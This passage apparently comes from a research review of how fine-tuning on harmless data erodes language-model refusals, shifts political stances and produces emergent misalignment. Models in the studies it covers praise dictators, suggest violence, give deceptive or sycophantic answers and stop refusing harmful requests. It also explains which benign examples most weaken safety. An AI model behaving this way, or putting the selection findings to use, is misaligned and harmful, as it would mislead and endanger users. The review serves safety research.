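Elasticity concerns the sizes of datasets, so it can't easily explain why 100 examples of one kind do more damage than 100 of another. The gradient-conflict explanation starts from that difference. One training step on a benign example $b$ changes the weights by $-\eta g_b$, where $g_b$ is the example's gradient and $\eta$ is the learning rate. To a first approximation, the loss on a harmful answer $h$ then changes by

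$$\Delta L_h \approx -\eta\, (g_h \cdot g_b)$$

If the two gradients point in similar directions, their dot product is positive, so the loss on the harmful answer falls and the model becomes more likely to give it. Training on a soup recipe could have this effect if it changed the weights in the same way as training on a recipe for poison.

He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What's in Your "Safe" Data?*, looked for benign examples that resemble harmful ones in this sense. After training on 100 of them, a model complied with more than 70% of harmful requests, compared with less than 20% after training on random examples. Many of the selected examples were lists, bullet points or mathematics. The conference version, *What is in Your Safe Data?* (2024), also tested 100 lists and 100 mathematical examples picked at random from Alpaca. Training on either set weakened refusals more than training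 on a random sample of the whole dataset, so format alone accounts for some of the effect.

Format also mattered in Bach and colleagues' experiments. The examples with the largest gradients tended to be classification tasks and short factual questions, which an aligned model would answer at length but the dataset answers in a word or two. Training Qwen2.5-7B on the fifth of Dolly with the largest gradients raised its attack success rate from 2.1% to 18.4%, compared with 12.7% for a random fifth and 5.8% for examples with moderate gradients. Capping the size of the updates was not enough to prevent the damage, which suggests that the choice of examples matters, not just how far they move the weights.

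Low-conflict data can still weaken refusals a great deal, although conflict evidently affects how much. If conflicting examples were the main cause, a dataset without them should leave refusals largely intact, but Guo and colleagues report that random, high-conflict and low-conflict subsets of Alpaca all broke safety to a comparable degree. Some of their figures differ more than "comparable" suggests. For the Llama model with 256 extra safety examples, 100 low-conflict examples produced an attack success rate of 54.2%, against 83.0% for random ones. Low-conflict examples chosen by a different ranking method produced a rate of 61.8% for the same model. For the model with 10,000 extra examples, that method's low-conflict subset did more damage than the random one (70.6% against 63.4%).

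This doesn't quite refute the explanation. A low-ranked example conflicts less than the rest of Alpaca, but it may still conflict. Conflict can also change as the weights change, so a ranking made before training may be out of date a few steps later.

Some harmless data changes refusals more directly, by teaching a model to answer harmless requests it used to refuse. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) reported in *Safety Offset Learning* that this can, under some conditions, also make the model answer harmful requests. That is a risk for anyone trying to make an over-cautious model refuse less. This effect is probably not the main reason training on Alpaca weakens refusals, since aligned models already answer most everyday instructions.

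### Leaving a safe region

Another explanation treats safety as a region in the space of possible weights, which researchers call a safety basin. Small random changes to an aligned model's weights barely affect its refusals, but beyond some distance the refusals collapse abruptly. Bach and colleagues, who take the idea from Peng and colleagues, found that training on large-gradient examples left a narrower basin. A model can therefore still refuse most harmful requests, but a smaller weight change in the next round of fine-tuning could make its refusals collapse.

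On this view, harmless training should do little damage at first and much more later. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tracked the weights of Qwen3-8B while fine-tuning it on 5,000 harmless examples from Dolly. The weights moved consistently in the "danger direction", which they had already identified as the direction the weights move during training on harmful data. A safety score fell only from about 5 to 4 during the early, fastest movement, then dropped below 1 after the movement slowed.

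The timing fits a basin with a steep edge. The direction of movement is harder to interpret, because Wang and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to find the danger direction but direct preference optimisation to find the opposite "safety direction". The harmless training was also supervised fine-tuning, so any supervised fine-tuning might produce some of the movement towards danger, whatever the data. That movement could still be harmful, since safety fell when the researchers artificially moved the weights along the danger direction. But the basin mostly describes where refusals fail, and doesn't explain why training on Dolly would move the weights towards the edge.

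### How curvature could steer training

In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) try to derive mathematically how fine-tuning on harmless data changes a model's weights in the directions that refusals depend on. They first consider a random update, which fine-tuning evidently doesn't resemble. If refusals depend on only $d$ directions in a space of $n$ weights, a random update puts an average of $d/n$ of its squared length into those directions. With 100 sensitive directions and a billion weights, that is one ten-millionth, so a random update would hardly ever matter.

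The first step is to define the damage. Let $\theta^*$ be the weights of the aligned model and $\Delta\theta$ the change that fine-tuning makes. The safety loss $\Delta u$ is the fall in the average log-probability that the model gives to ideal answers on safety prompts. If the aligned model already matches those ideal answers exactly, $\Delta u$ equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new models on these prompts. That divergence is zero when $\Delta\theta = 0$ and can never be negative, so its slope at that point is also zero. For small changes, the leading term is therefore quadratic:

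$$\Delta u \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{\top} F\, \Delta\theta$$

The Fisher information matrix $F$ measures how sensitive the model's answers to safety prompts are to each possible change in the weights. Suppose a model has just two weights, and $F$ has diagonal entries of 100 for the first and 0.01 for the second, with zeros elsewhere. Moving the first weight by 0.1 changes the answers by $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 100 \times 0.1^2 = 0.5$, while moving the second by the same amount changes them by 0.00005.

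Next, Springer and colleagues assume that $F$ has a few large eigenvalues and many tiny ones, so only a few directions are sensitive. If $P$ projects the change $\Delta\theta$ onto those directions and $\lambda$ is the smallest curvature among them, the safety loss is at least about $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda \lVert P\Delta\theta \rVert^2$. Moving twice as far in the sensitive directions quadruples this lower bound.

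It remains to work out how far training moves in those directions. Let $g$ be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the start, and $H$ the matrix of its second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. Treating training as a continuous process that always moves downhill, the position after time $t$ is

$$\theta(t) - \theta^* = -t\,g + \tfrac{t^2}{2} H g + O(t^3)$$

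The first term is the initial velocity multiplied by time. Springer and colleagues assume it has almost no component in the sensitive directions, so someone who checked only the first step would think the training was safe. The second term is an acceleration, which arises because the downhill direction turns as the weights move. Nothing prevents it from turning towards the sensitive directions, and if it does, movement into them grows as $t^2$.

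The damage grows as the square of that movement, so it grows as $t^4$. Writing $\gamma$ for the strength of the acceleration into the sensitive directions, weighted by their curvature, the result is

$$\Delta u \gtrsim \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{\gamma t^2}{2}\right)^2 = \tfrac{1}{8}\gamma^2 t^4$$

If the loss follows this quartic law, doubling the training time multiplies the loss by $2^4 = 16$. A safety loss of 0.001 after 50 updates would become 0.016 after 100 and 0.256 after 200. If training instead moved in the sensitive directions from the start, the loss would grow as $t^2$, and doubling the time would quadruple it. A quartic curve stays nearly flat and then climbs steeply, so measurements at a few points could make a smooth process look like a sudden jump. The law applies to log-probabilities, not to the attack success rate, which can't rise sixteenfold from 10% because it can't exceed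 100%.

Springer and colleagues' claim that the loss of safety is inevitable holds only under their conditions. One condition is that training accelerates towards the sensitive directions, and they don't prove that every harmless dataset causes this. Their law also covers only an early stretch of training. If the initial gradient has a slight component in the sensitive directions, that component dominates at the very beginning, and the omitted higher-order terms dominate later. The assumption that the aligned model is perfect matters less, because an appendix replaces it with a weaker assumption.

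The proof has a gap. The quadratic formula for the damage ignores terms of order $\lVert\Delta\theta\rVert^3$, and since the weights move a distance proportional to $t$, those terms can be as large as $t^3$. For small $t$, $t^3$ is bigger than $t^4$ (0.001 versus 0.0001 at $t = 0.1$), so the lower bound in the published proof could be negative in the period the law describes. A better argument may close the gap, since a loss that can't be negative can't start out as a cubic, but the paper doesn't give one.

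Springer and colleagues did not test the exponent directly. A direct test would record the safety loss at many points early in training and plot it on logarithmic axes, where the quartic law gives a straight line with a slope of 4. They instead confirmed that the eigenvalues of $F$ fall off sharply. They also calculated an "overlap score", which estimates how much a model's weight change lies in the sensitive directions, for two small models and seven datasets. When they trained all the weights, the score was generally higher for datasets that made the models more harmful. One exception was a set of 100 Alpaca examples selected by He and colleagues' method, which did a lot of damage without a clearly higher score. This is a problem for the explanation because, in full fine-tuning, that set did the most damage of the four datasets that contained no bad advice or harmful answers. Two of the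 other three datasets contained bad medical or financial advice, whose effects some researchers explain by a change in the model's persona.

With low-rank adaptation, the score did not track the damage clearly. Springer and colleagues suggest that the adapters change which directions matter. They also write that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness, but their results include two exceptions. Llama-3.2-3B scored 1.11 on a five-point harmfulness scale before fine-tuning, and 1.10 after adapter training on either dialogue summaries or school mathematics.

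### From recognising a request to refusing it

Guo and colleagues argue that a model learns to represent harmful content during pretraining, and that alignment training teaches its later layers to turn those representations into refusals. They call this connection "output routing". In their account, fine-tuning on harmless data disturbs the connection but leaves the model able to recognise a harmful request.

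To find where the change happens, they measured sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the Fisher matrix for one block of weights. A high value means that a small change to those weights in some direction would strongly affect the model's answers. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, sharpness for refusals fell further in the middle layers but rose 11.2-fold in the last layer. In a model trained to answer science questions, last-layer sharpness for correct answers rose only 1.2-fold, and accuracy fell from 90.9% to 77.4%.

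They also converted the model's internal state after each layer into token probabilities, to see whether it favoured a refusal or an answer. In the fine-tuned model, the signal for refusing still grew through the later layers, but the signal for complying started earlier and ended higher. This is probably the most direct evidence for the routing account, because it shows that the refusal signal was outweighed rather than removed.

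In another experiment, they copied internal states from the aligned model into the fine-tuned one, one layer at a time, as each model began its answer. Copying the state after the last layer restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing. This result is weak evidence of where the damage occurred, because only a normalisation step and the conversion into token probabilities come after that layer. Copying its output should therefore restore nearly all of the preference wherever the damage is. The results for earlier layers, where the effect was smaller, are better evidence of the location.

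Refusals were also easy to restore. After training on 100 Alpaca examples, ten safety examples returned the attack success rate to 0%, and 50 were enough after training on 5,000. Starting each answer with an apology cut the rate from 85.7% to 34.85% for one Llama model, and from 59.6% to 2.12% for another with more safety training. Guo and colleagues conclude that the model still knew what to refuse, since ten examples or a fixed phrase could not have retaught it.

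The apology doesn't support this conclusion very well, because the same trick made a pretrained Llama-2 safe even though it had no safety training to keep. The recovery from ten examples is stronger evidence, but it needs a comparison with a pretrained model. If ten examples also taught that model to refuse, quick recovery would show that refusing is easy to learn, not that the earlier training had survived. In tests by Guo and colleagues, the repaired models kept most of their general ability, although one lost 10.6 points on a reading test. Those tests don't show whether the models had also started refusing harmless requests.

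The severity of the training is also a concern. After 5,000 Alpaca examples, the Llama models scored between 28% and 31% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. Few people would deploy a model in that state, and the result is consistent with Kim, Kwak and colleagues' argument that poor settings cause much of the damage in such studies. Low-rank adaptation was far gentler. With it, the standard Llama model's attack success rate fell from 6.2% to 2.4% after 100 examples, then reached 44.8% after 5,000. An account of fragile routing has to explain this delay as well as the sudden collapse. Guo and colleagues attribute the delay to smaller changes near the output that accumulate during training.

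### Is an aligned model sharp or flat?

The two geometric accounts use the same quadratic formula and agree that a few directions account for most of a model's sensitivity. They disagree about how sharply curved the aligned model is before harmless fine-tuning. In Springer and colleagues' account, alignment lies in sharply curved directions from the start, and harmless training bends towards them. Guo and colleagues found that safety training made the model about 100 times flatter across most layers, and that sharpness returned near the output only after harmless fine-tuning.

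Part of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Eigenvalues of 100, 1 and 1 are just as concentrated as eigenvalues of 1, 0.01 and 0.01, but the second set represents curvature 100 times lower. Springer and colleagues' measurements show concentration, which isn't in dispute. Their theory also requires high curvature, and they didn't compare curvature before and after alignment. If curvature in the last layer rises elevenfold during training, their formula, which uses the curvature at the start, could badly underestimate the damage.

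Guo and colleagues' result may also depend on how they estimated $F$. The calculation should use answers drawn from the model itself, but they used fixed refusals, and the prompts came from the same set as the extra safety training. Suppose the model either refuses, with probability $p$, or complies. Measured with fixed refusals, its sensitivity is proportional to $(1-p)^2$. When $p$ rises from 0.9 to 0.99, this falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, a factor of 100, just because the model has become more confident. With answers drawn from the model, the sensitivity is proportional to $p(1-p)$ and falls only about ninefold. The flattening after safety training and the sharpening after fine-tuning could therefore partly reflect that the model refused reliably and then stopped. That wouldn't explain why the middle layers became flatter while the last layer became sharper, so the location of the change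 may still be a real finding.

An experiment could settle this by measuring sensitivity without relying on fixed refusals. Researchers would take the pretrained, aligned and fine-tuned versions of one model, estimate $F$ from each version's own answers to new prompts, and then move the weights a measured distance along the most sensitive direction. The damage from moving a distance $\alpha$ is about $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda\alpha^2$. If alignment makes a model 100 times flatter, the aligned version's weights should move ten times as far as the pretrained version's before its answers change by the same amount. If they can move no farther, the flatness came from the measurement method.

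Repeating this after every update would also show the order of events. In Guo and colleagues' setup, training on 100 examples takes only 25 updates, so this would take a modest amount of compute. If Springer and colleagues are right, the sensitive directions are sharp before the first update, and the weights drift into them at an increasing rate. If Guo and colleagues are right, the last layer starts out flat and becomes sharp as the refusals fail. If the layer becomes sharp only after the refusals have failed, the sharpness is an effect of the failure rather than its cause.

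## Can fine-tuning change a model's opinions and character?

Fine-tuning can change a model's opinions and character, at least in experiments. Training on a few hundred answers about economics can shift a model's answers about crime and the environment. Training on a few thousand examples of insecure code has led a model to recommend violence to people who asked harmless questions.

### Measuring an opinion

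Bhatia and colleagues, who sort a model's answers to questions of judgement into support, neutral and oppose, define its value on a topic $T$ as three averages:

$$v_\theta(T) = \big(\bar{p}_{\text{support}},\ \bar{p}_{\text{neutral}},\ \bar{p}_{\text{oppose}}\big)$$

Each figure is the probability that a judge model, GPT-4o, assigns to that stance, averaged over five answers to each question on the topic. The test has 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics, selected from prompts that people in 75 countries wrote for an earlier dataset. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers by hand and agreed with the judge on 92%.

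Drift magnitude is the change in one of these averages between two points in training, $t$ and $t'$:

$$M_s(t,t') = v_{\theta,t'}(T)_s - v_{\theta,t}(T)_s$$

Drift time is the fraction of training steps that pass before the average comes within the 95% confidence interval of its eventual peak or low point.

Suppose the judge gives five answers to one immigration question neutral probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.7, which average 0.8. The neutral score, averaged over all 50 questions, might rise from 0.40 before training to 0.70 afterwards, a drift of +0.30. If support falls from 0.35 to 0.20 and opposition from 0.25 to 0.10, each has a drift of −0.15. The three drifts always sum to zero because the three probabilities sum to one. If training takes 2,000 steps and the neutral score comes close enough to its peak at step 200, the drift time is 200/2,000, or 0.1.

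A model that firmly supports half the proposals on a topic and firmly opposes the rest gets the same average score as one that picks a side at random each time.

### Where a model's first opinions come from

Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned four pretrained models, two from Meta's Llama-3 family and two from Alibaba's Qwen-3 family, on either WildChat or Alpaca. WildChat consists of real conversations between people and a chatbot, while Alpaca is the synthetic instruction set that also weakens refusals. On immigration, WildChat raised the smaller Llama model's neutral score by 0.38, with a drift time of just 0.09. Alpaca raised the neutral score by only 0.01 but raised the support score by 0.15.

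These differences reflect the training data. Of the examples related to the test topics, 72.3% in WildChat were neutral, while 67% in Alpaca were supportive. People normally use both datasets to teach a model to follow instructions, but the models also picked up the datasets' stances.

The preference optimisation that followed changed stances less, because the preferred and rejected answers in ordinary preference data differ mostly in style, not position. Bhatia and colleagues call this drift minimal, which is a little too strong. On climate change, training on one popular preference dataset raised support by 0.20 with PPO and 0.27 with SimPO. Both increases were larger than the rise in support for immigration after training on Alpaca.

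One set of synthetic training pairs gave opposing answers on immigration, with the supportive answer marked as preferred. Support for immigration drifted by 0.53 under DPO and 0.15 under SimPO, but did not drift under PPO. PPO probably prevented drift because it penalizes distance from the starting model, since weakening that penalty allowed more drift.

All four models started as pretrained models, so the WildChat and Alpaca results show how a model first acquires a manner of answering. A finished chat model that someone downloads and trains on company documents already has one. The new documents could plausibly shift its stances too, but that is an inference from these experiments.

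### Shifting the opinions of a finished model

In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) tested this on models that had already been through alignment training. They wrote 200 economics questions and had a language model answer each from a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced viewpoint. The answers were dry, academic and factually defensible, and mentioned no parties or politicians. All the datasets passed OpenAI's screening of fine-tuning data. They then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on each dataset and had a judge model rate each resulting model's answers on other topics on a left–right scale from 0 to 1.

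Training on the right-leaning answers moved GPT-4.1 an average of 0.186 to the right on topics outside economics, and training on the left-leaning answers moved it 0.168 to the left. More ordinary business data had similar effects. Fifty answers about hiring, performance reviews and workplace conflict, written in the style of a human-resources consultant, moved it 0.152 to the left. The model's answers to questions such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious barely changed.

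Even training on the balanced answers moved the model's politics to the right. Language models typically lean left, so this could be a move towards the centre, and whether that is a fault depends on what politics one thinks a model should have. But a company that trained on balanced material would probably not expect its model's politics to change at all.

The effect was much smaller in the open-weight model, Gemma-3 12B, which moved 0.04 to the right after right-leaning training and 0.09 to the left after left-leaning training. GPT-4.1's shift was also modest on an outside opinion survey, where its partisan score went from 0.05 to 0.01 after right-leaning training and to 0.07 after left-leaning training. Part of the effect may be word association, because the training also changed choices that a political outlook would not explain, such as which way to turn at a fork in the road. GPT-4.1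 chose options such as "right", "clockwise" and "starboard" 47% of the time before training, 54% after right-leaning training and 42% after left-leaning training.

Other narrow data can change political answers without shifting them in a consistent direction. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026), models trained to favour coastal or southern American teams did not take on the politics of those regions. Both groups of models answered many questions differently from the original model, but their answers mostly changed in similar ways. The paper suggests that the models may simply have learned to express opinions, since the original model usually denied having any.

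*A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) compared a model with eight fine-tuned versions of it in 2,693 runs of political questionnaires. Average scores differed significantly after fine-tuning, but the size of the effect depended on how the prompt was worded. A difference between one run before training and one run after is therefore weak evidence that the model's opinions changed.

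Fine-tuning on a different tone alone can change more than a model's opinions. Graham and colleagues rewrote accurate answers about food safety in the voice of a wellness magazine. After training on these, GPT-4.1 was less likely to contradict users who described dangerous delusions, and its score for pushing back fell from 0.74 to 0.58. This looks more like a change in character than in opinions, since the model became more agreeable when it should have objected.

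A model can also carry behavior that is right in one setting into another where it is wrong. For instance, a model trained to share patients' details with their doctors might start sharing them with employers. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports such effects after training only on examples that were appropriate in their own context, so checking each example separately would not have revealed the problem. Depending on the model, misaligned answers rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1% on tests of gender equality, and from at most 2.4% to 11.9–31.2% on tests of privacy.

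### Emergent misalignment

The best-known change in character is emergent misalignment, which Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, praising dictators and suggesting violence as a way to make money quickly. The effect largely disappeared when the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course, so the apparent purpose of the answers must have mattered a great deal.

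The measured rate of misalignment depended heavily on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley and colleagues judged 20% of answers misaligned on eight selected questions, but 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) notes that the team picked the eight questions afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour.

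Emergent misalignment is different from a loss of refusals. A model that has lost its refusals helps someone who asks how to rob a bank, whereas an emergently misaligned one may propose robbing a bank to someone who only said they needed money. OpenAI researchers saw that answer from a version of GPT-4o trained on incorrect advice about car maintenance. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) also reports the effect in a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse, and so had no safety refusals to lose. Before training on bad advice, that version scored 7% on the misalignment test because of a few narrow faults. Afterwards, it was about as broadly misaligned as the ordinary version given the same training.

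Wang and colleagues got similar results by fine-tuning models on wrong advice about health, law, education, careers, personal finance, mathematics and science. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones, and correct answers to the same kinds of question did not cause it. This matters for accidental drift because someone assembling a dataset is more likely to overlook a subtle error than an absurd one.

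Most of these datasets came from language models told to give bad answers. In Wang and colleagues' tests, human-written data caused broad misalignment only when the trained model was slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used chemistry answers from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment than the most upvoted ones, but the upvoted ones caused some too. This result is more worrying because a hobbyist could easily regard highly rated answers as safe training data.

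### The persona account

Wang and colleagues explain emergent misalignment as a change of persona. A pretrained model has learned to imitate many kinds of author, and alignment training makes it answer as a helpful assistant. On this account, bad training examples fit a reckless or malicious speaker better than a helpful one, so fine-tuning on them shifts the model towards that speaker on every topic.

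Bayes' rule gives a rough picture of why small clues could add up. Suppose a model's answers could come from a reckless persona $R$ or an assistant persona $A$. After training examples $(x_i, y_i)$, the odds between them are

$$\frac{P(R \mid D)}{P(A \mid D)} = \frac{P(R)}{P(A)} \prod_{i} \frac{p(y_i \mid x_i, R)}{p(y_i \mid x_i, A)}$$

If the odds of the reckless persona against the assistant start at 1 to 10,000 and each example is 1% more probable under the reckless persona, 1,000 examples multiply the odds by about 21,000, making that persona about twice as likely as the assistant. If the user asked for insecure code to teach a class, a helpful assistant would write it too, so each example is about equally probable under both personas and the odds barely change. Training doesn't carry out this calculation, but it illustrates how the security-course framing could block the effect.

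Wang and colleagues looked for such a persona inside GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features. Of 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after training on bad advice, then tested the effect of strengthening or weakening each one. Ten had a strong effect on misalignment. Adding the strongest, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it made misaligned models behave better. They also trained a reasoning model, o3-mini, by rewarding wrong answers, and its written reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona.

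Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) did similar experiments on four open-weight models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. Strengthening single features in aligned models produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. When they searched a million web documents for text connected with these features, they found recurring stories about villains and domination, which fits the idea that the personas come from pretraining.

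### A causal test

These studies found their features by looking at models that were already misaligned. Nadaf instead looked for a persona in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. The model processed each answer in a set twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the same speaker as cautious. Since the answer was identical both times, the difference in the model's internal activity reflected the description of the speaker.

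For each of four domains, this gave a subspace of four directions out of 5,120. On a scale where 1 means identical, the four subspaces overlapped by 0.513 on average, compared with 0.00078 for random ones. Nadaf then removed the persona subspace from the model's activity throughout fine-tuning on bad advice. If the columns of $U$ are perpendicular directions of length one that span the subspace, removing it from an internal state $h$ gives

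$$h' = h - UU^{\top}h$$

When Nadaf removed the persona directions, broad misalignment fell from 27.7% of answers to 0.0%. Removing a random subspace of the same size left it at 27.5%. Nadaf then added the persona directions to the original model without any fine-tuning. Misalignment rose from 0.3% to 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4% as the strength of the added directions increased, while adding a random direction had no effect.

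The removal result is less decisive than it looks, because the model also failed to learn the bad advice it was trained on. Its score for giving such advice fell from 0.902 to zero. If the intervention kept the model from learning that advice, there was nothing to spread to other topics. Nadaf acknowledges that the intervention may have removed the model's ability to portray a bad character at all. The addition result avoids this problem but is less surprising, since Nadaf found the directions by contrasting reckless speakers with cautious ones.

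Removing the subspace after the model was already misaligned eliminated only 36% of its misalignment, so the subspace seems more important for learning the behaviour than for producing it.

Nadaf's experiments also failed to reproduce the control result that made the original finding striking. The model gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time after training on insecure code, and 4.5% to 8.0% of the time after training on the same code framed as teaching material. A more sensitive measurement at the first step of training showed a small difference in the expected direction, but that difference did not appear in the model's answers. These results all come from one model of moderate size.

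### Objections to the persona account

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that models fine-tuned on harmful data gave more harmful answers to questions that more closely resembled that data. If the models had simply taken on an evil persona, this resemblance should not have mattered much. The researchers measured how far 822 test prompts were from the training data in the original model's internal representations. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the correlation between distance and harmfulness after fine-tuning averaged −0.73. They averaged the scores in groups of up to 20 prompts, which makes the pattern look more regular than it is for single prompts. When they instead told the original models to act evil, the correlation averaged only −0.08.

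The format of the data also affected misalignment. Rewriting bad advice as code, or insecure code as advice, reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5% even though the content stayed the same, so the effect can't depend only on how bad the examples are.

Li and colleagues also challenge the idea that one internal direction controls misalignment in every model. They trained a model called Olmo on bad medical advice, which made 4.48% of its answers misaligned. Removing the misalignment direction found in that model reduced the rate to 1.30%, but removing the direction found in an Olmo model trained on insecure code raised it to 15.28%. Nadaf found that fine-tuned models had changed in nearly the same direction, but all three of those models had learned from bad advice, on medicine, finance and extreme sports. Li and colleagues also found similar directions among advice-trained models, so the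 apparent disagreement mostly concerns models trained on code.

These results are compatible with a weaker version of the persona account, in which fine-tuning makes a harmful persona more likely but some prompts bring it out more than others. That version would have to explain why models' self-descriptions don't always match their behaviour. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) trained one Qwen model on six kinds of harmful data. Some of the resulting models described themselves as misaligned, but others produced harmful answers while still identifying as aligned AI systems. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that a shift towards darker characters is only part of the change, and examines how fine-tuned models answer questionnaires while playing different roles.

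### How common is it?

Many models do not show the effect. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models on secure and insecure code. They counted a model as emergently misaligned only if the version trained on insecure code was significantly worse than the one trained on secure code, which separates the effect of insecure code from any general damage that fine-tuning does. GPT-4o showed the effect, but only two of the open-weight models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, showed it in both training runs. Three others showed it in one of two runs. When DeepSeek-V3.1 had to complete a sentence about being betrayed by someone, the version trained on secure code wrote about ending the friendship, while the version trained on insecure code wrote about threatening the person with a gun.

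In these models, misalignment appeared late in training, after they had learned on average 93% of the insecure-code task. Zhang and colleagues found that misalignment usually grew as the training loss fell. These findings can both be true, because a model can keep fitting its training examples more closely long after it has learned the task. If so, a model's risk depends partly on how long its maker trains it.

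Researchers also disagree about how easily the effect can be reversed. Wang and colleagues used only 200 harmless examples to remove it from a model trained on insecure code. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reproduced emergent misalignment, but found that rapid recovery largely disappeared after controlling for answer length. Nadaf replies that the length difference came from safe answers that Rao and colleagues generated themselves, not from the earlier studies' datasets. This limits how far the criticism applies to Wang and colleagues' result, but doesn't confirm that result.

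### Separating misalignment from other damage

A fine-tuned model might give a harmful answer because its character has changed, because it no longer refuses, or because it has become less competent, and a single misalignment rate can mix these causes together. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) introduced EMERGE, a benchmark designed to separate them. It has 3,202 test items covering eight behaviours: deception, sycophancy, hallucination, discrimination, abusive content, hostility to humans, dangerous content, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It leaves out items from the domain of the training data and measures refusals, general ability and coherence separately.

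If $r_b(M)$ is the rate of behaviour $b$ in the original model and $r_b(M')$ the rate after fine-tuning, the score is

$$\Delta_b = \frac{r_b(M') - r_b(M)}{1 - r_b(M)}$$

The score is the rise as a share of the largest possible rise. If a model's deception rate went from 60% to 77%, the score would be $0.17/0.40 = 0.425$. A rise from zero to 42.5% would get the same score, so the starting rate matters when interpreting the score.

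Domingues and colleagues trained eight open-weight models on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. The table gives results for five of the models, averaged over the datasets.

| Model | Average score, all behaviours | Deception score | Change in refusals (points) | Change in ability (points) | Change in coherence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | −6.3 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
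| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | −4.1 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | +2.5 | +1.3 | −14.2 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | +0.9 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.0 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

Gemma-3-12B's deception score rose sharply after training, although the model refused slightly more often and kept its general ability. Lost refusals or lost competence can't easily explain the rise. Ministral's result is less clear because its ability and coherence both fell. For four of the behaviours, including dangerous content, the benchmark counts a refusal as the aligned response, so a model that only stopped refusing could look misaligned. Changes in deception, sycophancy and discrimination are therefore better evidence of a change in character.

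Fine-tuned models with the same score on Betley's eight questions could still differ considerably in other behaviour. Among 1,317 such pairs, the typical pair differed by 0.28 on at least one behaviour, about four times what random variation in the test items would produce. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code gave a rate of zero on Betley's questions, which would suggest that it had done no harm, but a score of 0.18 for discrimination.

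The benchmark found no clear link between size and vulnerability, whereas Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent misalignment only in open-weight models with more than 200 billion parameters. This link was stronger when they fine-tuned models on medical data instead of code. But none of the models in EMERGE has more than 200 billion parameters, so the results may not conflict. Each EMERGE result also comes from a single training run. Qwen3.8-27B's near-immunity may be due to its unusual design, since the adapters left part of its network unchanged.

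### Publicly shared models

All the changes in opinion and character described so far occurred in models that researchers trained for experiments. There is less evidence about derivatives that people share, and most of it concerns harmful requests. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) compared 213 adapters from Hugging Face, all made for Qwen3-14B or Gemma3-12B, with their base models on 1,523 harmful prompts in 13 categories, such as violence, fraud and political persuasion.

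The adapters' effects varied widely. Many made their models riskier and some made them safer, but it was also common for risk to stay about the same. The most frequent label covered 44% to 65% of cases in the test sets, and the scores of a rule that always predicted it imply that this label was "largely unchanged". The study measured how far models complied with harmful requests, but didn't test whether they had become deceptive, changed their politics or begun to suggest crimes unprompted.

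The laboratory results give some reason to look for such changes, because people might well fine-tune models on workplace advice or highly rated chemistry answers. But most of the open-weight models that Schreiber and Goldstein tested did not become consistently misaligned even after training on deliberately insecure code, so such changes could be rare among ordinary derivatives.

Asking a model whether it has changed is unreliable. Yoshida and colleagues asked fine-tuned models whether they had become safer, riskier or neither in a given category. In one test, the Qwen models answered correctly 12.9% of the time and the Gemma models 29.4%, both below the 33.3% expected from random guessing. A small add-on trained to report such changes raised these figures to 72.6% and 60.6%, but always giving the most frequent label would have scored 64.6% and 53.7%.

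## What do merged, distilled and compressed copies inherit?

A merged, distilled or compressed copy usually keeps most of its parent's abilities, but not always the parent's refusals. A distilled model can also pick up preferences that are never mentioned in its training data.

### How merging works

Most merges combine models that people fine-tuned from the same starting model. If the starting weights are $\theta_0$ and one derivative has weights $\theta_i$, researchers call the difference $\Delta_i = \theta_i - \theta_0$ a task vector. The merged weights are the starting weights plus a weighted sum of task vectors:

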